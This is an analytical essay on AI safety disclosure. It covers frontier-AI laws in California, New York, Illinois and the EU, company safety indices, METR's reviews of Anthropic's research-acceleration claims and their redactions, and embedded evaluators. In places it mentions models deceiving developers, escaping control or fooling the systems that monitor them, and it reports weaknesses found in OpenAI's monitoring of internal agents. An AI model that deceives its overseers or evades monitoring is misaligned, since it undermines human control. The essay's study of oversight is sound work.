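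The details of a proposal are better evidence for or against the capture argument than the sincerity of the person making it. A company that cared only about its own convenience would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws. Anthropic's June framework would have overridden them only on the specific safety matters that a federal law covered, and in November Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. He also asked for the government to have the power to block training, which officials could use against Anthropic. These choices weaken the capture argument, but the bill with the low computing limit supports it.

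A company's self-interest can also help pass a good law. For years, the chemical company DuPont opposed limits on CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. It supported international controls in 1986, when it had reason to expect profits from substitutes, and the treaty that followed put the ozone layer on course to recover. But independent scientists had measured the damage, and governments could count the tons of CFCs each country produced, whereas the AI companies asking for limits hold much of the evidence that limits are needed.

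## What the law requires and how much companies publish

Securities law protects people who buy shares. Three US states and the European Union have also adopted rules on what the largest AI developers, regardless of who owns them, must disclose about catastrophic risk. These rules mostly require documents that were previously voluntary and let each company choose its own tests and thresholds.

### Four sets of rules

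California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, though most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can contain these summaries, so companies that already wrote detailed cards had little to add.

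The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The definition does not cover a chatbot that harms its users one at a time.

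The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, goes further. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no other state requires such an audit and few firms have both the auditing experience and the technical knowledge to do one.

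The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, a company sends a full report on a model to the European Commission's AI Office and publishes a summary only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
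| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| What the public sees | Framework, and risk summaries at release | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary |
| What only regulators see | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
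| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. The company must tell readers what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. The company makes the initial decision about whether a fact counts as a trade secret.

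The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in one quarter of 2026, so $1 million is about eight minutes of its revenue. A late amendment to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The European maximum would be about $2 billion for a company that sold at Anthropic's rate for a full year. But the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls talks with developers the AI Office's "first tool of choice", so large European fines are unlikely to come quickly.

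The American definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophe, theft of a model or loss of control that causes injury or death, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Another late amendment limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July and September 2026 caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment, so it probably had no duty to report them to California.

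European reporting rules are broader. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious damage to property within 15. They must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, so the European rules might have covered some of the break-ins.

### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 forbids developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban can apply to statements outside official reports, such as those in an essay or an interview. Only the state attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the penalty.

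The law exempts a statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption should protect a company that rates a risk as low after careful testing, even if a later accident proves it wrong. If the company had ignored a test that its model failed, its belief might have been sincere but not reasonable. If its own experts had told it the risk was high, it would struggle to show good faith.

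A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The law also requires large developers to publish risk summaries, but they can be vague, since "we consider the risk acceptable" is much harder to disprove than "we put the risk at 2%".

Companies' published statements in the law's first year mostly count against the claim. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, OpenAI rated a model "critical" for cybersecurity, and Amodei predicted that AI agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The penalty is probably too small to have deterred them. If publishing a frank sentence carried a 5% chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine would be $50,000, far less than the same sentence might cost the company in a shareholder suit.

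Safety documents can also be vague when developers don't face this kind of liability. Chae and colleagues found that the model cards for popular open-weight models often rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the model was tested or when it failed. Most of those models are probably too small for SB 53 to cover.

Still, outsiders cannot see the sentences that lawyers removed. A better test would count specific, checkable claims in safety documents from before and after January 2026, and compare developers the law covers with those it does not.

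The law gives companies a clearer reason to make vague promises. It penalizes a large developer that breaks its own framework, but lets the developer decide what to promise in it. A promise to consider pausing at a certain threshold is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to pause. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

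The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. California's SB 53 is unlikely to be the main cause, because OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, before the law passed, and Anthropic cited competition as its reason. But the law makes firm promises slightly riskier for companies than soft ones. New York's law may offset this a little, because it requires a framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", words that California's law leaves out.

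### Statements as evidence in court

Lawyers also use developers' statements in cases under older laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responded that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

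In that case, the states are using OpenAI's reassurances against it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that a month later, on 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

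This second suit faces serious obstacles. California lets private groups sue under its main unfair-competition law only if they have lost money or property, although the state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization may qualify if it diverted staff time to counter the practice it is suing over. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry that legislators have chosen to allow. Even if this suit fails, the warnings could matter in other cases, because courts generally accept a party's own words as evidence against it. An essay in which a chief executive predicted a type of harm would be very useful to an injured person who has to show that the company should have foreseen it.

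Suppose a company's tests find that its chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 2 of every 1,000 conversations about suicide. If the company publishes the figure, a bereaved family can use it to show that the company knew of the risk. A state can call the company's advertising misleading if it promises strong protections and omits the figure. The company might conclude that not testing is legally safest, which would be the worst outcome for users.

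The two lawsuits make this bind look worse than it is. The attorneys general are suing over ChatGPT's effects on its users, while the nonprofits are mainly worried about more powerful models. A company can consistently believe that its current chatbot is safe enough to sell and that a much more capable successor might be catastrophic. A clear warning can also help a company in court if it reaches the people at risk, though an essay for policymakers does little to warn a teenager's parents. A company is hardest to defend when it describes a grave danger and then increases it, because its lawyers must explain why it went ahead.

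Legislators could make candor less risky for AI developers by keeping their safety findings out of lawsuits for damages, as federal law does for the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident. This might lead to franker reports, but it would deprive injured people of some of their best evidence. The state AI laws offer much less protection. They exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, but a court can still order a company to hand over the documents behind them.

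### Which companies publish the most

The Future of Life Institute compared nine companies in its Summer 2026 index. It collected public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Seven experts then used 37 indicators to grade the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

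*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, covers openness more broadly. It scores 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about training data, computing power, the models themselves, and how people use them.

| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, information sharing | Transparency Index, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
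| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | 41 (Google) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 31 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | Not scored |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | D | 26 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | 14 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | 32 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | 18 |

Both indices put Mistral and xAI near the bottom. Mistral, a French company, came last in the safety index, and xAI tied for last in the transparency index with Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The safety index's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or a procedure linking its capability thresholds to release decisions. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, but the reviewers criticized it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

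A company's score can depend heavily on what an index measures. DeepSeek failed the safety index but scored slightly higher than Meta on transparency and only three points below OpenAI. It publishes a lot about how it builds its models and little about their dangers, while the leading American companies do roughly the reverse. IBM got the highest transparency score, 95. It is not trying to build the most powerful models and loses less by describing its own.

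Both indexes measure more than how much a company publishes about risk. The safety index's grade for information sharing depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organized in October 2025. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers also changed some of the questions and some of the companies scored, so openness may have declined less than the scores did.

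### Why some companies publish little

Developers whose training stays below the computing limits have fewer legal duties. Researchers usually estimate the computing used to train a model as six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, from December 2024, with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American limit and a third of the 10²⁵ at which the European rules for the most advanced models normally begin. Newer models may be larger, but a company that trains efficiently can build a strong model without reaching either limit.

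However, the law does not explain the low scores of xAI and Mistral. SB 53 counts the revenue of xAI's parent, SpaceX, so xAI almost certainly has the same duties in California as Anthropic. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Mistral among the companies that signed the European code. Meta refused to sign the code but scored much higher than Mistral on safety. The safety index stopped collecting evidence two months before European regulators could impose fines, so a later edition may show more effect from the law.

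Companies also differ in how much they gain from a reputation for safety. Anthropic uses its reputation to attract businesses and researchers. Developers of open-weight models compete more on price, performance and freedom to modify the model. Chae and colleagues found that users did not favor models with thorough cards. According to the safety index, Mistral's leaders have often played down extreme risks, so a long report about those risks would not fit their message well. The transparency index suggests that even the large American companies want only to avoid an embarrassingly low score and have little reason to lead.

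A company that has done little testing has few results to report. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F for risk assessment. Some of them may have kept results private, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the questionnaire. Z.ai did answer it and still failed, which suggests that it had not done much testing.

Chinese developers may also be writing for officials rather than the public. China requires companies to assess the security of public AI chatbots and then register them with the government, and the companies give much of this material only to officials. The safety index's reviewers thought that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected these rules rather than the companies' own efforts, and criticized the companies for leaving plans for highly advanced AI to the government. The indices may therefore underestimate what the Chinese government knows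 about these models, though they correctly show how little everyone else can learn.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company publishes a system card when it releases a model, but it may already have used the model for months. If it used the model to help build the next one, the public reads about the model's dangers only after the model has begun to influence its successor. If the company never releases the model, it never has to publish a card. One of the models that broke into outside systems during Anthropic's tests was an unreleased research model.

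The laws require little public disclosure that would fill this gap. SB 53 requires a company to publish a report only when it makes a model available to others. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the European code likewise ties its risk process to major deployment decisions, such as a market release. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish their assessments of internal use, but legislators removed this requirement. Companies instead send California a confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. In New York, the regulator must agree to any other schedule.

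Neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what a company should disclose about internal use, Charnock and colleagues point out. They propose a list that covers any model a company uses for sensitive work, such as AI research or running its own infrastructure, even if the public can use the model too. A company would report:

- how the model scores on public tests of AI research skills, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to running models that it uses this way
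- which tasks the model does, and whether it usually works unsupervised for seconds, minutes, hours or days
- what proportion of changes to the system that trains new models a human expert reviews
- which safeguards are in place, and whether staff have tried to make the model fool the systems that monitor it
- who may use the model, which uses the company forbids, and what it will do if the model behaves badly

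The company would update its test scores after every major internal upgrade, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

The items on supervision and human review are probably the most useful. Public test scores become less informative each year as models approach the maximum, but a fall in the share of changes that people review would show directly that the company was handing over control. That share could also be compared between companies, unlike Anthropic's count of lines of code and Google's count of changes that needed a person. It could still mislead, because an engineer who approves 200 changes an hour is barely reviewing them. Companies would therefore also have to report how long reviewers spend on changes and how often they reject them.

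Companies could give the more sensitive details only to regulators, but a state office that receives a short summary cannot easily tell whether it is accurate. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more cannot solve this problem, because some details should stay secret and others take an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors to examine internal use as well as released products. The audit in the Illinois law partly does this, since a company's framework must explain how it manages risks from internal use and the auditor checks whether the company followed the framework. But the company writes the framework itself, so an auditor could find that it complied even if its commitments were weak.

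## Withheld evidence and outside reviewers

No US state will require AI developers to hire an outside auditor before 2028. In 2026, outsiders could therefore examine the companies' private evidence only on terms the companies accepted. METR published the most detailed reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research. Anthropic showed METR much more evidence as the year went on, but also removed more of the important evidence from what METR published.

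### A survey of 16 employees

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of how well models work alone had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

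The survey's main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, after modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% gave the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

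Five of the 16 employees initially chose a different answer. Anthropic messaged the five, then reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but warned that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

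Questioning only the people who gave worrying answers also corrects only the mistakes that raised the number of worrying answers. Suppose that two of the five had misread the question, and so had two of the other 11. If everyone had understood it, five people would still have given a worrying answer, but the company would report only three worrying answers because it checked only the original five.

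Anthropic wrote in its risk report that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, though it told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR listed this as a significant problem in its original review, and wrote an updated review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the text. The mistake did not change the conclusion, but nobody could have found it from the risk report alone, and METR learned of it through its correspondence with Anthropic.

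The wording of the survey may also have influenced people. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the table with the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered both this and the small sample minor faults. If one in six of Anthropic's researchers had believed that the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

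METR's more basic objection was to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation.

METR agreed with the risk report's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. By late April the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months, with no credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research, and METR had tested the model itself. With only the evidence in the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed. This matters for models that a company uses internally but has not released, because reviewers cannot draw on months of public use.

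### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic was also reporting publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...", the doubling named in its AI research threshold (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

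METR read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator in it implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. In a year at that speed, a company would make about 11 days less than two years' progress at the old rate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was accurate as a best guess, but it would have been just as accurate if the figure had been 1.1. A very suspicious reader could have reasoned, like Grossman's apple buyers, that a company with a figure of 1.5 would have said "less than 1.6". But most people would probably have concluded that Anthropic was comfortably below its threshold. Only the private version included the company's own doubts, which would have corrected that impression.

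Commercial secrecy does not explain this choice well. Rivals would have learned very little more from "roughly two" than from "less than two", and in November Anthropic let METR publish a similar figure.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not. The cause of the acceleration mattered as well as its speed, and Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the acceleration in 2025.

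Anthropic had probably not crossed the threshold, but the public version hid how close it was. METR's correction came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it concerned. If Anthropic was by then improving its models twice as fast as before, it made more than seven months of progress at the old rate in that time.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its August review alongside a much larger study, for which it had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team for the study, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Brinsa, METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR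 did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumptions about the tests. For instance, if many tasks are almost equally hard but are scored as far apart in difficulty, a model that suddenly passes them all will appear to have made a large jump in capability. Other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and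 most fitted the data about equally well.

METR got a figure of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that the gap could exist because earlier scores understated Anthropic's progress, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Evidence from the unreleased models supported a lasting acceleration. Including those models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It also made it harder to argue that a single strong model, the first Mythos, had caused a one-time jump. Someone who knew only the models Anthropic had released could reasonably have attributed the acceleration entirely to that jump.

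METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October. If Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled and the effects of the causes add together, the company would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it thought other factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

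Anthropic's employees did not agree on how much AI had contributed. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and now they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate was right, Amdahl's law suggests that research as a whole sped up much less.

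The study found no evidence that AI working without people could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. But researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

### What Anthropic removed

The public figures alone are consistent with almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling. METR believed, partly because of evidence it could not publish, that the true figure was around 2 and that AI had caused most of the change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

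Mowshowitz inferred from the redactions that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR warned that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. That evidence had left researchers at both METR and Anthropic very uncertain, so publishing it might have made the dispute better informed without settling it.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

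Anthropic's reason is a good one for some of the material. A rival that knew which bottleneck Anthropic had just removed, and how, could save months of work. That would hurt Anthropic commercially, and it could also harm the public if it made the race between companies faster. People who want AI development to slow down should therefore oppose sharing such details with every developer.

Competition is a weaker reason to withhold forecasts and overall estimates, which would do little to help a rival build a better model. Forecasts also carried legal risk because Anthropic was about to sell shares. This may have been another reason to remove them, though Anthropic did not mention it. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it, and outsiders cannot judge whether each redaction was necessary.

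The redactions most hinder readers in judging how much of the speed-up AI caused, the question they disagree about most. A critic who thinks new training methods explain the speed-up cannot examine the estimates that persuaded METR otherwise. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued for openness in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra wrote that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators' honesty but not their judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell the rigorous ones from those who are too friendly to the companies. Cotra also pointed out that competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information privately, so they learn about one another's safety methods mostly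 from published documents.

Cotra and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to, because they were mostly discussing different information. Other companies can become safer by copying a published method for monitoring AI agents, but they can also copy a published method for training models faster. Measurements such as the rate of algorithmic progress are the hard cases, because the public needs them to judge the danger and rivals can use them to judge their own position.

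Publishing the evidence later would reduce the commercial harm. If a rival is six months behind, much of what it could learn from Anthropic's October data will be out of date within a year. But decisions about thresholds and laws sometimes have to be made sooner. Readers would mainly use the delayed evidence to check whether METR's judgment had been good and decide how far to trust its next report.

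Anthropic also changed its mind about what it could publish. On 4 December, it released its pretraining loss curve but refused to give the unredacted METR report to a committee of the British Parliament.

### A request from Parliament

Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee overseeing business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. Byrne asked the company either to provide the full METR safety report within a week or to explain each redaction.

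Anthropic did neither. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the removed information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White gave this reason for the redactions as a whole. White added that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that withholding the evidence made those conclusions hard for others to verify.

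Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that a company might have to keep secrets from the public, but thought it could still show them to a committee whose job was to scrutinize AI developers. Anthropic's explanation had also strengthened his concern that the companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

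Byrne's point is strong, because Anthropic had objected to rivals seeing the evidence, and members of Parliament do not compete with it. But Anthropic has some reason to doubt that a committee would keep its secrets. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents from the head of a small software company who was visiting London. The committee published about 250 pages of them, although a California court had sealed them.

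Commons committees can formally demand documents but have little practical power over a company based abroad. The US Congress has much more power over Anthropic. Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knows.

### Terms of access

METR worked under stricter terms in its earlier reviews. Anthropic could veto METR's February review and the one by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it removed nothing from either. It removed most of the best evidence from the larger October study, over which it had no veto. The number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness, because a company has little to redact when it shows reviewers little confidential information.

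Anthropic announced the new terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees became embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to its own staff's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI described its own arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

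| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six people from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Broad access, similar to an employee's | Work that OpenAI and each evaluator agree on |
| Payment | METR takes none, but receives free use of AI models | METR takes none |
| Veto over publication | No | No, evaluators publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
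| Delay | METR published its October study a week after its access period ended | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Right to disclose redactions | METR can report that Anthropic removed something and whether a finding depended on it | METR's general policy is to disclose this |

OpenAI admits a wider range of organizations, so one group's blind spots are less likely to affect every report. Anthropic gives one group broader access, which matters because an evaluator that can only answer agreed questions may miss a problem nobody thought to include. The scope of a review can also shrink after the work begins. Partway through METR's October study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion.

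The right to disclose redactions is valuable even though readers still can't see the missing evidence. Without it, they might have thought that the 1.9 estimate and the interviews were all METR had. A statement about redactions can also reassure readers. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it identified, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. According to METR, the companies decided which private evidence it could publish but had no editorial control.

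Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thought many of these relationships would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

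Bank examiners also work mostly in secret. The public can accept this because examiners work for the state and can order a bank to change what it does. METR has no such power over Anthropic and can influence it mainly by publishing what it finds, so redactions weaken METR much more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner.

The objection about independence is harder to assess. During the October study, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR refuses payment from the companies it evaluates, but it still has a reason not to upset them, because it needs their permission to do this kind of work. It acknowledged that criticizing redactions might cost it future access.

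METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled is weak evidence of METR's independence, because it came out two weeks before the company sold shares and investors may have welcomed it. METR showed more independence when it found Anthropic's February evidence inadequate and the August wording too reassuring, since neither finding helped the company. Mowshowitz adds that, before the October study, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for evidence of one.

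METR also found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, during a three-week exercise with Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but that METR had not verified this. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, raised a related concern about the new arrangements, telling TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

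### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

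The three researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to decide who is right, and both accounts may be partly true. A researcher could break a real rule by sending METR a confidential document through an unapproved channel, even if the document concerned a danger that METR had come to study. A company has to be able to protect its secrets, but it could also enforce a broad rule selectively by punishing people whose disclosures embarrassed it. It would help to know whether OpenAI treated similar breaches unrelated to safety the same way.

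Other employees may become more cautious whatever the reason for the dismissals. A researcher who notices a problem but is unsure whether the rules allow discussing it with METR could now be fired for guessing wrong, and can avoid that risk by staying silent. METR may then hear less, and neither METR nor its readers will know what it missed. A redaction is less harmful in this respect because METR can at least report that it exists.

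California's SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not protect reports to a private evaluator. Agreements with embedded evaluators could partly fill this gap by specifying what employees may tell them and protecting employees who share that information.

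### A finding that a government agency confirmed

Anthropic and OpenAI released even less evidence for a claim they made on 5 December 2026. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

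The companies had told the US government first. Three days before the statement, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the newer standards. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The agency saw no immediate threat.

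This makes the discovery easier to believe than METR's estimate, although METR published far more detail. An expert who sees a proposed attack on an algorithm can check the mathematics and sometimes run the attack. A company may even be able to prove that it has broken a digital signature system without explaining how, by signing a message with a key it does not own. No similar demonstration could prove that AI caused 80% of an acceleration, and METR had to guess even after seeing the evidence.

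OpenAI's agreement is also useful evidence, because a rival would have little reason to support Anthropic's discovery if it were exaggerated. Both companies could, however, benefit from appearing to have powerful models. The agencies' involvement matters more because they have their own cryptographers, do not need the companies' permission to continue working, and would look foolish if they endorsed an error. But the British confirmation is not fully independent of the American one, since it followed an American briefing.

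Both companies also acted on their claim by bringing their own switch to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027. This will take work they could have avoided if they did not believe the discovery. The switch is weaker evidence of how serious the weaknesses are, since most large organizations will eventually have to make it anyway.

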